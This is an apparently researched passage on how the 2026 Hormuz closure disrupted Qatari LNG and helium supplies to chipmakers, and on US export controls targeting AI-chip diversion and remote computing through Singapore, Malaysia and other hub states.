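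On 2 March drones hit an energy installation at Ras Laffan and a water tank at a power plant in Mesaieed, another industrial city. The state company QatarEnergy stopped LNG production that day as a precaution, according to Novinite's *Global Gas Shock* (2026). It also stopped making associated products, according to S&P Global's *QatarEnergy suspends LNG production after military attacks* (2026). On 3 March it was notifying some buyers of force majeure, which excuses a supplier from a contract because of events beyond its control. It declared force majeure publicly on 4 March.

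The lasting damage came more than two weeks later. Missiles hit Pearl, a plant that turns gas into liquid fuels, on 18 March, and several LNG facilities in the early hours of 19 March. *QatarEnergy statement on missile attacks on LNG facilities* (Casey, 2026) dates the two attacks separately, while some later accounts put both on 18 March. Iran had threatened energy plants across the Gulf after Israel attacked the Iranian side of the gas field that Iran shares with Qatar, so these strikes seem to have been retaliation rather than a way to enforce the closure.

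QatarEnergy said the missiles had cut its LNG exports by 17% and its helium exports by 14%, and that repairs would take three to five years (The Peninsula's *Missile attacks cause estimated loss of $20 billion in annual revenue* (2026)). The helium loss was 309.54 million cubic feet (about 8.8 million cubic metres) a year. Stopping production altogether removed about 62 million cubic metres a year, or 5.2 million a month, according to Middle East Forum's *Why the Iran-Israel War Matters for the World’s Helium Supply*.

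World supply had been running at about 184 million cubic metres a year and demand at 170 million, a surplus of 14 million. The damage alone would have left

184 − 8.8 ≈ 175 million cubic metres,

still slightly more than buyers wanted. With all of Qatar's production missing, the world had only

184 − 62 = 122 million cubic metres,

which is 28% less than demand. On these numbers the missiles by themselves would not have caused a world shortage, and most of it came from the closed strait and the shutdown that went with it.

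Phil Kornbluth, a helium consultant, agreed in October that the strait was the main problem, saying in Marketplace's *Helium is back on the U.S. list of 'critical materials'* (2026) that the shortage would probably end if it opened. Edison's *The Iran war may have triggered the next global supply shock*, the investment research that provided the supply and demand figures, instead treats the destroyed equipment as the main reason this shortage is worse than earlier ones. That would be right if the helium plants had suffered more damage than QatarEnergy reported. The operators at Ras Laffan did not answer CBS News' questions about the plants for *Helium is way more important than you might think*.

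### The forecasts and what happened

Early forecasts underestimated how long Qatar's helium supply would be disrupted. In March, Anish Kapadia of the consultancy AKAP Energy estimated that Qatar might lose about 30% of its helium production in 2026. Qatar exported 18 LNG cargoes in the first six months of the war, down from 509 in the same period a year earlier, according to Business Today's *LNG traffic through Hormuz returns, but remains 80% below pre war levels*. If helium production fell by a similar proportion, Qatar had lost nearly half a year's production by the end of August.

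As a result, the spot price of helium, which buyers without a long-term contract pay, had doubled by mid-March and tripled by October. The increase was manageable for fabs. If helium makes up half a per cent of a chip's cost, as in the earlier illustration, tripling its price adds one per cent to that cost. Buyers for whom helium is a bigger expense had more reason to give it up.

Kornbluth's forecast about replacement supply has held up better. In April he told Axios that the market could eventually offset more than half the loss, and that supply would be tightest at first, while suppliers moved containers to new filling points (*Iran war deflates critical helium production supplies*, 2026). By July the United States was the leading source of helium and other noble gases for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan, according to Wang's *US becomes top helium source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan*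 (2026).

Much of this was a change in who received the helium, because the United States could not quickly make more. UA.News' *US recognizes helium as a critical material* reports that the country produced 81 million cubic metres in 2025 and exported 38 million, and that its plants were at the limit of their capacity. CBS News cites census data showing that American helium exports have risen by 70% since the war began. If export volume had risen by 70%, a year's exports would take about 65 million cubic metres and leave only 16 million of new production for domestic users, down from 43 million. Part of the increase probably reflects higher prices, and suppliers have also drawn on helium stored in caverns.

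Some American users have received less helium than usual. A laboratory at the University of Chicago, which needs liquid helium to keep its magnets cold, could get only half as much from its regular supplier as in the previous year (CBS News' *Helium in short supply as Iran war continues, with spot prices tripling*). One of Polar Semiconductor's three suppliers restricted its deliveries. The American government could do little to help because it had sold its helium reserve in 2024.

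Russia imposed controls on helium exports in April, and Ukrainian attacks on its energy plants reduced supply further. On 10 July China temporarily banned helium exports without saying when the ban would end. Its commerce ministry said the purpose was to protect domestic supply. That is believable, since China imports more than 85% of its helium, according to Trivium China's *China bans helium exports to protect domestic supply* (2026). China therefore had relatively little to withhold, but the ban still made things harder for chipmakers elsewhere in Asia.

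None of this appears to have stopped much chip production. *Asian chipmakers' shift to US helium raises concentration risk* (Wang, 2026) reports that, as of the end of July, fabs in Taiwan, South Korea and Japan had avoided broad disruptions from the helium shortage, which does not rule out smaller ones. In November a chemistry professor told Marketplace that she had not heard of any company closing a plant.

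Early in the war, SK Hynix said there was "almost no chance" it would be affected, because it had varied suppliers and enough in stock. The company had an incentive to reassure its customers, but nothing so far has clearly proved its claim wrong. Profits at SK Hynix, Samsung and TSMC are a poor measure of the shock, because demand for AI chips and memory was so strong in 2026 that a company could lose some output and still earn more than the year before.

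### How a stock shortens the harm

A buffer stock lasts longer than its size in days of normal use suggests, because a buyer rarely loses its entire supply. Suppose a fab holds enough helium for S days, loses a share g of what it needs each day, and has to wait R days for a new supplier. Then

days of harm = R − S / g

or zero if the stock lasts until the new supply arrives.

If a fab with 30 days of helium loses 60% of its supply and needs 100 days to replace it, the stock fills the gap for 30 / 0.6 = 50 days. The fab then runs short for 50 days instead of 100. If it can also cut a fifth of its normal use by recycling helium and postponing less important work, the daily gap falls to 40% of normal use, the stock lasts 75 days and the shortage lasts 25. With the same savings, a 40-day stock would cover all 100 days.

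In April, South Korea reportedly had enough helium to last until at least June, more than three months after the war began. Those stocks gave its chipmakers time to pay premiums for American helium and get the containers to Asia. They would have been much less useful if no other country had been willing to sell.

Taiwan's gas reserve was smaller, at 10 to 11 days of supply. Taiwan got 34% of its LNG from Qatar, so by the same calculation the reserve could have covered the missing share for about a month. Ships already at sea on 28 February added perhaps two weeks. After that, Taiwan had to buy gas elsewhere, burn more of another fuel or use less electricity.

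Gas was also harder to replace in such quantities. Qatar normally exported more than 6.5 million tonnes of LNG a month, so in six months it lost nearly 38 million tonnes. American exports rose by about 14%, or 15 million tonnes, over the whole of 2026. Asian prices had nearly tripled by late September. Rich buyers can usually find cargoes at such prices, partly because poorer buyers can't afford them. Expensive electricity does a fab much less harm than a power cut, which can ruin wafers during processing.

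### Air freight through the Gulf

The war also delayed air freight. Doha and Dubai are major hubs for cargo between Asia and Europe, and Iran fired missiles at Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. Many European airlines had already lost access to Russian airspace in 2022, so avoiding the Gulf left them with fewer direct routes. Longer flights burn more fuel and may have to carry less cargo.

This mattered less for American data centres, because planes carrying servers and chips from Taiwan to the United States cross the Pacific, far from the Gulf. Shipments to Europe and to data centres in the Gulf itself were more exposed. Even so, in May, during the war, the United Arab Emirates announced that Nvidia chips had arrived in Abu Dhabi. Unlike Qatar's gas, a few pallets of valuable chips could be flown by another route.

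### What Iran gained

The closure gave Iran bargaining power against a much stronger enemy. The United States agreed in June to a memorandum that would have ended its blockade of Iranian ports, and the strait was one of the main subjects of the talks. Iran also collected some fees and could reward friendly countries. But the memorandum lasted only three weeks, and by November the United States was again blockading Iran's exports and refusing to recognise the permits.

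Iran does not seem to have bargained over chips. It granted exemptions based on a country's relations with the United States and Israel, and when it closed the strait again in June, it cited the fighting in Lebanon. It could in principle have let helium containers out in return for a concession from South Korea, but there is no sign that it tried. The governments most worried about helium could not end the American attacks, just as India and Kenya could not reopen Suez.

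The United States had the power to end the shortages, but they both helped and hurt it. Its producers sold more LNG and helium at higher prices, but its drivers were paying over 50% more for petrol in the autumn than in January. Oil therefore put far more pressure on Washington than helium did. Iran was also harder to intimidate than the Netherlands or Mexico would be in a dispute with the United States, because it had already suffered the escalation that those countries would fear.

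The helium shock has increased Asia's dependence on the United States, which Wang describes as a new concentration risk. A lot of American helium comes from a single plant in Wyoming. In October the Energy Department added helium to its list of critical materials, which makes more federal funding possible for producers, but new plants take years to build. Canada has a fifth of the world's helium reserves but only about 2% of production, and has to truck its helium to the United States for liquefaction, according to CityNews' *Helium demand balloons as Mideast supplies deflate* (2026). The United States, which writes the strictest chip controls, now also supplies much of the helium its allies need to make chips, though it has not used this to pressure them.

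### Qatar owned the gas but not the passage

Qatar suffered some of the heaviest losses, although it had not joined the attack on Iran. The International Monetary Fund expected its economy to shrink by 8.6% in 2026, after forecasting 6.1% growth before the war. Qatar produces helium while processing natural gas for export. When ships stopped taking its liquefied natural gas, the storage tanks filled up and the plants could not keep running just to produce helium, even though trucks could have carried the helium around the strait to ports in Oman or Saudi Arabia.

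Saudi Arabia could send some of its oil through pipelines that avoid the strait, but LNG has no such bypass, and Qatar has ruled out building a gas pipeline for this purpose. Its energy minister says this would cost too much because the gas would have to be liquefied in another country before tankers could load it. Qatar could reconsider if it expects to lose exports like this again, but a pipeline would need another country's permission, and that country could then demand a share.

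Iran most wanted the United States to change its behaviour, which Qatar could not bring about, so the bargaining model used for Russian gas does not fit well here. In that model, a producer with no alternative route splits the gain from trade equally with the country that controls the route. On those terms, Qatar might have been willing to pay Iran a great deal. Qatar also hosts a large American air base, which makes it difficult for Qatar to pay Iran openly. But it could mediate, and in June it helped the United States and Iran arrange a renewed ceasefire between Israel and Hezbollah, the Iranian-backed group in Lebanon.

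By the autumn Qatar was relying on ships that crossed the strait with their transponders off. This was risky, as attacks had hit at least three LNG tankers between July and early October. Qatar was using at least 34 tankers, which were about 18 years old on average, compared with 10 for the world's fleet, according to Soha's *Qatar báo tin vui lớn đến cả thế giới*. In mid-October, The Jakarta Post reported that exports were on course to fall sharply that month. But later data in The National's *Qatar LNG exports hit highest level since war began* (2026) show that loadings rose from 21 in September to 35 in October. Trackers may have initially missed ships that had their transponders off, which would explain the difference. In November there were at least 41 loadings, and Qatar was on course to export 3.3 million tonnes that month, about half its pre-war volume.

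Helium output should rise with LNG production. But helium is shipped in containers, not in LNG tankers, so the recovery in gas exports does not show how much helium has reached Asia. Kornbluth expected Qatar to take at least five weeks to restart production, even with the strait fully open. On 21 November satellites detected heat at 9 of Ras Laffan's 14 LNG units, so part of the restart had already begun.

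QatarEnergy can still borrow cheaply. EnterpriseAM's *QatarEnergy is lining up new LNG capacity and a dozen empty carriers* (2026) reports that the company arranged a $3 billion loan from four Chinese banks in October and expects a new LNG unit to start production in the first half of 2027. The unit will replace some of the capacity that the missiles destroyed, but its gas will also have to pass through Hormuz.

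## Singapore, Malaysia and the chips that pass through them

Iran disrupted an early stage of chipmaking through fuel and helium, while Singapore and Malaysia are involved after the chips are made. Nvidia, the American company that designs most AI processors, bills many of its customers through Singapore, and Malaysia hosts much of the region's new data-centre capacity. Since early 2025 Washington has pressed for closer checks on chips that might be sent on from there to China. In November 2026 it also began requiring licences for most advanced chips sent to either country.

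### Billing in Singapore, data centres in Malaysia

Singapore accounted for 22% of Nvidia's revenue from chip sales in 2025 but used only 1% of the chips, according to HeadTopics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia*. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said most chips recorded as sales to Singapore go straight to other countries without entering the country.

The gap attracted attention in Washington, partly because of its timing. Singapore's share of Nvidia's revenue rose from 8.5% to 18% in the fiscal year after the United States tightened its chip controls in late 2023, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. asks Malaysia to 'monitor every shipment'*. But Nvidia records revenue by billing location, so the rise does not show where the chips went. Its Singapore subsidiary booked $104 billion in 2025, including some from sales in Taiwan and China, according to CNA's *Nvidia halts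 chip shipments to Southeast Asia*, a republished Financial Times report.

Singapore's powers over a shipment depend on whether the goods pass through the country or are only billed there. Customs officers can open a crate that changes planes at Changi airport, but they never see a server that flies from Taiwan to Malaysia on a Singapore invoice. In that case, the government can still investigate the company that placed the order, question its directors and check whether its declarations were true.

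By November 2026, Malaysia's trade ministry was tracking 117 approved data-centre projects, of which 55 were operating, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs tilt Malaysia’s data centres towards American giants* (2026). The Straits Times' *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling* reports that data centres rose from 0.4% of the investment Malaysia approved in 2021 to 43.9% in the first half of 2026, when they were worth RM95.8 billion (about $23 billion). It also cites an industry estimate that about half of the country's 1.4 gigawatts of data-centre capacity serves the Chinese market.

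Chinese companies can rent that capacity from cloud providers and train their models remotely. American rules allowed much of this until November 2026. Indian Defense News' *Nvidia Halts AI Server Shipments To Four Southeast Asian Nations* (2026) cites research estimating that remote data centres in Malaysia and elsewhere provide about 24% of China's AI computing capacity. The figure is secondhand and combines several countries, but even half as much would be far more than anyone has shown to be smuggled through the region.

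### What each government checks

In March 2025 Malaysia's trade minister, Zafrul Abdul Aziz, said the Americans wanted servers to reach the right data centres "and not suddenly move to another ship", according to Gao and Hawkins's *Malaysia to tighten controls over Nvidia chip flow on US pressure*. Malaysia formed a task force, and that July it began requiring a permit for high-performance American AI chips leaving the country. The permit covers exports, transshipment and transit, according to Fulcrum's *The US-China AI Chip War*. A trader therefore needs one even for goods that stop in a Malaysian port without formally entering the country.

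However, Malaysia does not require a licence to import the same chips, and its data centres do not have to tell the government who their customers are, which makes the exit permit much weaker. If 1,000 servers arrived in a year and exporters applied for permits to send 50 abroad, officials with a record of the arrivals could look for the other 950. Without that record, they know only about the 50 whose owners asked permission, who are the least likely to be smuggling.

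Nvidia covers part of the gap through its contracts. The Straits Times reports that it requires its cloud partners to supply some information about their customers and to limit Chinese business to 49% of the services they offer. The Malaysian government can't enforce these terms because they are promises to Nvidia.

Singapore says it does not enforce other countries' export controls, but will act against businesses that break its own laws or use the country to get around those controls. In early 2025, prosecutors charged three men with fraud for allegedly misleading the server makers Dell and Super Micro about who would finally use their machines. Singapore said it had traced the servers as far as Malaysia, and they may have contained restricted Nvidia chips. Because the alleged victims are the suppliers, a Singapore court can try the case, and so help Washington, without deciding whether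 American export law applies in Singapore. France and Britain fought Washington over the reach of that law in 1982.

Prosecutors can use this method only when someone has lied, so it does not cover a company that tells Dell the truth about its data centre and later rents it to a Chinese customer.

Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, says his government knows exactly how data centres in the country use their advanced chips, and he has offered to help American officials check. Malaysia could not make the same claim. Singapore's task is presumably easier because it has far fewer chips to track.

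### The evidence of diversion

C4ADS (2026), a Washington research group that investigates illicit trade, searched Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and company registers for restricted Nvidia chips. It found 50 shipments worth about $13.4 million that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. It also found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted chips between July 2025 and January 2026.

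The shipments were small, averaging about $270,000 each, and their combined value would pay for only a tiny part of one large data centre. C4ADS considers its totals almost certainly too low, since it counted only chips that the documents named, and smugglers have every reason to mislabel them. The study is good evidence that the route exists, but it doesn't give a reliable estimate of how much passes through it.

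Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, is a much larger and less settled case. C4ADS estimates that it imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware from 2022 to 2025, more than 300 times the value of the shipments C4ADS traced to China. Importing the hardware was not itself an offence, but American investigators want to know whether Megaspeed sent some of it on to China. C4ADS says only that the company's ultimate owners may have Chinese ties. Megaspeed denies evading the controls.

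Singapore's police and customs began investigating several companies, including Megaspeed, in February 2025 over possible false declarations about server purchases. That June, American officials inspected Megaspeed on site with Singapore's cooperation, and Nvidia says it stopped selling to the company the same month. According to HeadTopics' *US Adds AI Chip License Rules for Five Nations*, the United States put Megaspeed and its Thai and Malaysian units on the Entity List in late November 2026. The list is a US export blacklist, and being placed on it is an administrative decision, not a conviction.

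The most concrete evidence that chips reach China through Malaysia is a server rack with 72 restricted Nvidia Blackwell chips, found in a Shanghai data centre. Its Taiwanese manufacturer, Gigabyte, traced the serial numbers to a buyer in Malaysia. The Rakyat Post's *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia* reports that Gigabyte delivered the rack legally in late 2025 as a sample, with export permits and a signed promise not to resell it to restricted destinations. Gigabyte has not named the buyer and has asked it for an explanation. Financing documents link the rack to a facility associated with a former Megaspeed executive.

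Malaysia's exit permit requirement had been in force for months by late 2025, so whoever moved the rack either had no permit or obtained one with a false destination. Both possibilities expose a weakness in a system that relies on exporters to declare their shipments. The Rakyat Post also reports that the government admits it has no specific law to stop the re-export of chips. That is hard to reconcile with the permit requirement, unless officials mean that they can punish missing paperwork but have no general ban.

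Thailand has had similar trouble. Fulcrum reports that in May 2026 American authorities publicly flagged a Bangkok firm for allegedly helping to divert servers worth billions of dollars to Chinese companies. If the allegation is true, the traffic through Thailand was hundreds of times larger than everything C4ADS could document.

Leading Chinese laboratories did not always need the chips to be in China. Hindustan Times' *US curbs open up to scrutiny key pathway Chinese AI labs use* interviewed Ryan Fedasiuk of the Foundation for American Innovation, who said the White House had stated in the autumn of 2026 that the Chinese company Moonshot trained its Kimi K3 model on servers in Thailand. An exit permit for chips does not prevent this kind of remote use, because only data crosses the border.

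### Licences for five countries

BIS released its new rule on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later. According to BIS's *News and Updates* (2026), the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed BIS to issue it.

For over two years, companies in countries such as Singapore could buy advanced AI chips without a US licence, unless they had a parent company in China or another restricted country. That has ended for Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. Exporters now need a licence to send the chips to any of the five, and so does anyone who transfers them within one of those countries, such as a Malaysian distributor selling to a local data centre.

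BIS will judge each application separately. National Law Review (2026) notes that BIS will consider how effective the recipient country's export controls are and how well that country coordinates with BIS on enforcement. A government's cooperation can affect whether its companies get their chips. The Commerce Department can add more countries to the list.

Fedasiuk attributes the choice of the four Asian countries to their role in transshipment and rented computing. He is less sure about Brazil, but points to its growing computing capacity and looser rules on disclosing who runs a business.

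A recipient is exempt if its headquarters or ultimate parent is in the United States and the exporter files a monthly report. The report must list the parties and their parents, the destination, any further end users, the product, its computing power, the quantity and the date. Amazon can therefore equip a data centre in Malaysia without a licence, while a Malaysian company doing the same needs one. The exemption also keeps the rule from hurting American cloud companies, which avoids the mistake Reagan made when his export controls hurt Caterpillar.

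Shipments already on their way had 30 days to arrive under the old terms, according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026). The rule also makes it harder for chip designers in the five countries to have advanced chips manufactured without prior approval. It formally repeals the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, which the US government had never enforced.

### The limit on renting to Chinese companies

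Another part of the rule applies worldwide. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that chips are going to a data centre that gives certain companies access to more than 12 million TPP of computing power in total. These are companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or in Country Group D:5, which contains countries under an American arms embargo, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea.

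TPP is the number of operations a chip can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100 can do about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so

TPP of one H100 = 1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,800

12,000,000 / 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) gives a rounder figure of about 750 chips. Newer chips do more operations each, so a customer reaches the limit with fewer of them. An eight-chip H100 server draws around 10 kilowatts at full load, so 750 chips need about one megawatt before cooling. If Chinese customers really use half of Malaysia's 1,400 megawatts, together they use hundreds of times that amount, although much of the capacity presumably runs ordinary cloud services on other chips.

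Companies cannot easily avoid the limit by splitting up a contract, because BIS adds together the capacity of linked data centres that share work. It also counts computing power sold to a non-Chinese company that trains or supplies models for a Chinese one. The rule exempts systems that only recommend products or content to users, such as an online shop's ranking software, as long as they do not generate anything and the exporter files a notice.

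Exporters must find out who the data centre's customers are and how it checks them, including whether anyone in the restricted countries owns or controls them. If the data centre cannot or will not answer, BIS will presume that the exporter knew about the forbidden use, according to Holland & Knight. Nvidia and Dell therefore have to vet foreign data centres or risk legal liability themselves. The rules still apply after delivery, so an operator that takes on a large Chinese customer two years later needs permission then.

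Data centres that already provide a "significant volume" of computing to such companies must get a licence within 90 days of the effective date, which is 17 February 2027, or face restrictions on future supplies. A&O Shearman point out that the rule does not define "significant volume", though it seems likely to include anything above 12 million TPP.

BIS also interpreted an older control broadly. It says companies have always needed a licence to ship chips on behalf of a Chinese company, even indirectly, including chips for a data centre where a Chinese company remotely uses more than half the computing power. It says firms that took a narrower view should report themselves. Nvidia's 49% cap on Chinese business would keep a partner just below that threshold, but it offers little protection under the new limit, which does not grow with the size of the data centre. A provider that sold 49%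 of its computing power to Chinese companies would cross the new limit with only about 1,550 H100s.

Finally, countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions under the rule. Asianet Newsable's *US Tightens Restrictions On Remote Access To Advanced AI Computing Power* reports that foreign companies and individuals who take part in evasion could be put on the Entity List or temporarily lose access to American exports.

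Some of this may be open to legal challenge. Fedasiuk says that Commerce considered regulating computing power as early as the mid-2000s, but that its lawyers concluded it had no authority to do so. BIS now reaches the rental business by attaching the condition to the chips, which it clearly has the authority to control. Companies have until 19 January 2027 to comment.

### Halted servers and stalled loans

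Within about a week, Nvidia had told Dell, Super Micro and other manufacturers to stop shipping its servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia, according to three people who spoke to the Financial Times. Nvidia declined to comment, and Singapore's deputy prime minister, Gan Kim Yong, said he could not confirm the report (The Korea Times' *Singapore 'engaging' with local firms over US chip restrictions*). Indian Defense News describes the halt as temporary and says there is a way to release the shipments, but gives no date.

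A licence requirement does not oblige suppliers to stop all shipments, and it does not cover exempt American customers. But BIS had given no guidance on how to apply, and a supplier that guesses wrong risks penalties, so even some business with American companies may suffer. Firmus Grid, a cloud company that Nvidia backs, has projects in Malaysia meant for OpenAI and has agreed to rent capacity across the region to Meta. Such projects might qualify for the exemption if BIS treats Meta or OpenAI as the end user, but a cautious manufacturer may want BIS to confirm this in writing.

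On 13 November, before the rule came out, bankers told The Straits Times that about half of all financing deals for new Malaysian data centres had stalled while the parties waited for Washington to act, and that delays might last six months. After the rule, some bankers halted about $500 million in credit for Aolani, a Singapore cloud company that planned to lease computing power to ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok.

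The damage to Malaysia as a whole looks modest. CIMB, a Malaysian bank, estimates that growth in 2027 could be 0.19 percentage points lower if data centres suffered six months of disruption and builders postponed a quarter of the capacity under construction. That is its worst case, for an economy that grew by 5.5% in the third quarter of 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls*. The Business Times quotes analysts who expect American cloud companies to keep building because they are exempt. Malaysian operators with Chinese customers would lose business to these companies, but Malaysian construction firms might be barely affected.

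On 1 December Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told parliament that the country had asked the United States for a list of the companies importing Nvidia's chips. "We do not even know who is importing these chips," he said, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs*. He wants to put the buyers on a register so that customs officers can notice if the equipment leaves the country.

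### What the two governments could withhold

Farrell and Newman's panopticon effect should give hub states an information advantage, but in Malaysia's case BIS gains it instead. BIS will learn from the new licences and monthly reports who buys which chips in Malaysia, while the Malaysian government has to ask for that information.

Malaysia's ignorance is partly a choice. C4ADS used Southeast Asian trade data, among other sources, to work out who was importing and re-exporting chips, and Malaysia's customs service could presumably have tried the same. In the days before the rule, Johari said that data centres would have to disclose their imports of AI processors and their power use. Until that happens, Malaysia's request for a list is reasonable but also convenient, because it can't easily be blamed for failing to track buyers Washington hasn't named.

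Singapore's authorities also complained, saying on 12 November that they had received "limited information or assistance" from the United States in the 2025 investigation of Megaspeed and other companies. Washington may have been protecting its own inquiry, but both governments lacked information that the United States had or could get.

Each of them does control some things that Washington would find hard to replace.

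| Help a government could refuse | What the United States can do without it |
|---|---|
| Letting American officials inspect a data centre | Refuse licences for more chips |
| Stopping or seizing a shipment on its way out | Blacklist the companies after the fact |
| Sharing customs and company records | Demand the information from exporters |
| Prosecuting people who lie to suppliers | Charge them if they come within reach of American courts |

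Before November, refusing this help would have mattered more, because a Malaysian company could buy a server legally and only Malaysian officials could easily find out where it went next. Now the United States can stop the server before it leaves the factory. Nvidia would lose that sale, but demand for AI chips has been strong enough in 2026 that it could probably sell the server to another buyer.

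The host states keep more leverage over chips that arrived before the rule. BIS can threaten to cut off an operator's future chips unless it cooperates, which is a strong threat against a company that wants to grow but does not work on one that is already blacklisted. Megaspeed has already lost its American supplies, so if it still has restricted hardware in Malaysia, Washington needs Malaysian officials to find it and keep it there. That help is valuable because $4.6 billion of imports are in question.

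Neither Singapore nor Malaysia has tried to win concessions from its position in the chip trade. On 10 November the Malaysian minister Johari said that Megaspeed's Malaysian arm was not under investigation, because there was no credible evidence and no foreign government had asked for one. Three days later his ministry said that it had not cleared the company and was checking with customs whether any chips had left the country. By 18 November Malaysia was investigating, and after the blacklisting it told data centres not to host or serve the listed firms. It also told operators using chips of five nanometres or below to follow the American rule.

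Malaysia can say that it is only applying a supplier's conditions. The deputy trade minister, Sim Tze Tzin, told parliament that operators must comply with those conditions if they want advanced American chips, and that Malaysia would review possible re-exports under its own law and on its own evidence, according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister*. The Netherlands Overseas Trust similarly distanced the Dutch government from British demands, but its founders got trade concessions in return, whereas Malaysia has received nothing comparable.

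Malaysia may have gained some time by introducing its permit in July 2025. Washington was then preparing licence requirements for Malaysia and Thailand, and did not impose them for another sixteen months. But Thailand got the same delay, even though Fulcrum describes Malaysia as the country that acted quickest. Other causes, such as the administration's wish to sell chips abroad, probably mattered more.

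Singapore had cooperated for longer and had stronger controls, yet the rule put it in the same group as Thailand. After the announcement, its digital minister, Josephine Teo, met Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees BIS. They acknowledged a good record of cooperation and agreed to work on practical arrangements for "continued trusted access" to American technology, which could lead to faster licences. By then the Emirates had secured a presumption that BIS would approve their licences, through investment pledges and military help that Singapore did not match.

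The United States weakens its case for asking others to make sacrifices by letting its own companies sell chips to China. It licensed nearly 900,000 advanced Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, according to data that a congressional committee released in the same week as the rule. Those were not the newest models, and the licences came with conditions, but a Malaysian operator told to turn away a customer for 800 H100s might still wonder why. Europeans raised a similar objection to American grain sales in 1982, but they had their own turbine factories, whereas Malaysia has to buy its chips from American companies.

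### The trade agreement with Malaysia

Malaysia had already agreed on paper to support American export controls. In October 2025 it signed a trade agreement that cut the American tariff on most of its goods from 25% to 19% and exempted semiconductors and more than 1,700 other products, according to Malay Mail's *Trump’s new 10pc tariffs on Malaysia, what’s exempted and what comes next* (2026). Under Article 5.2, Malaysia "shall", through its domestic regulatory process, align with all American export controls in force and ensure that its companies do not undermine them. It must also cooperate in restricting business with firms on the Entity List.

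The American commitments in the *Agreement Between the United States of America and Malaysia on Reciprocal Trade* (2025) are much vaguer than Malaysia's. If the United States decides that Malaysia is cooperating, it "may" take this into account when applying its own export controls. The agreement also leaves either side free to impose new tariffs for national security. Another article restricts Malaysia's use of import licences on goods originating in the United States, but this should not prevent Malaysia from keeping a register of AI servers, because a simple record does not restrict anyone and most of the machines come from factories in Asia.

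Malaysia's trade ministry (MITI) played down the promise. *Frequently Asked Questions About the Malaysia–USA’s Agreement on Reciprocal Trade* (MITI, 2025) says Article 5.2 means only cooperation on sensitive goods, subject to Malaysian law, and that the country already had its Strategic Trade Act of 2010 for this purpose. The words "align with all unilateral export controls" are hard to read so narrowly, though the reference to Malaysia's domestic process gives the ministry's reading some support.

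The agreement is not in force, so its export-control terms do not bind Malaysia at present. It takes effect 60 days after both sides confirm that they have completed their legal procedures, and VietnamPlus' *Malaysia steps up tariff talks with US to cap duties at 19%* reports that Malaysia still had not ratified it in late November 2026. On 20 February the US Supreme Court had struck down the tariffs that the agreement was meant to reduce. In March Johari declared the agreement "null and void", according to The New Indian Express' *Malaysia exits US reciprocal trade deal after Supreme Court ruling*.

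Both governments still use the agreement. In July Washington introduced new tariffs over forced labour, and Malaysia qualified for a 10% rate because it had promised in the unratified agreement to ban imports made with such labour. In November the US trade representative proposed further tariffs of 18% on Malaysian goods over excess industrial capacity, and said the rate might be as high as 25% if talks and Malaysia's commitments under the agreement proved unsatisfactory. Johari had called the agreement void eight months earlier, but he relied on it when he replied that the Americans had promised a ceiling of 19%, as Malaysiakini's *'You promised us 19pct'* reports.

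The difference between an 18% and a 25% tariff gives a sense of what Malaysia could lose by not cooperating. An extra seven percentage points on all of its 2024 goods exports to the United States, worth RM198.65 billion, would come to nearly RM14 billion a year, or about $3.4 billion, though exemptions would reduce the sum considerably and American importers would bear some of it. Washington has not said that chip enforcement will affect the rate, but the timing suggests that it could. The final decision is due in the first quarter of 2027, around the time the 90 days run out for the data centres.

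### China's share of the business

China was Malaysia's largest trading partner in 2025, with 17.7% of its total trade, and Chinese demand helped fill Malaysian data centres. Opposition MP Wan Ahmad Fayhsal asked whether Malaysia would have to impose sanctions on China if the United States did. The ministry answered that it would discuss any such request and act only on shared concerns.

Beijing has legal means to retaliate as well. The Chinese decrees that threaten ASML could in principle also apply to a Malaysian operator that evicts a Chinese tenant. Fulcrum warns that strict compliance with American rules would, over time, deprive the region of a major source of investment in digital infrastructure.

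But China would also find it awkward to punish Malaysia for enforcing the rule. The Chinese government wants companies to use Chinese processors, but the country's leading laboratories still rely heavily on Nvidia's, above all for the early stages of training. Beijing would therefore be defending its own companies' dependence on American chips. Malaysia cannot easily threaten to fill its data centres with Chinese chips instead, because Chinese customers have been coming to Malaysia largely for the American ones.

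So far Malaysia has yielded to American demands on chips but resisted limits on Chinese investment. Johari repeated that data centres must follow American rules while attending a summit in Shenzhen, China. On 1 December Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim told parliament that he would not accept conditions that stopped Chinese companies from investing in Malaysia and producing chips there for China (HeadTopics' *Malaysia asks US for list of Nvidia chip importers*). American companies already do the same, and both the United States and China would need years to replace Malaysia's factories, though not its airports.

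## How export controls can be designed when third states hold the route

A government that wants to export chips but keep them out of China has to know where they go after delivery. It can claim legal authority over them wherever they are, limit how many each country gets, make sellers check their customers, track the chips electronically, send inspectors, or give the host country a reason to help. The host can ask for more in return when a method depends more on its cooperation.

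### Controls that follow the chip

The United States already claims legal authority over many chips outside its borders. When BIS rewrote its chip rules in November 2026, it kept the foreign direct product rule for AI chips worldwide. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a foreign-made chip covered by that rule stays covered when it is built into a server. Sellers must now also warn data centres that they will need American permission if they later rent large amounts of computing power to restricted companies.

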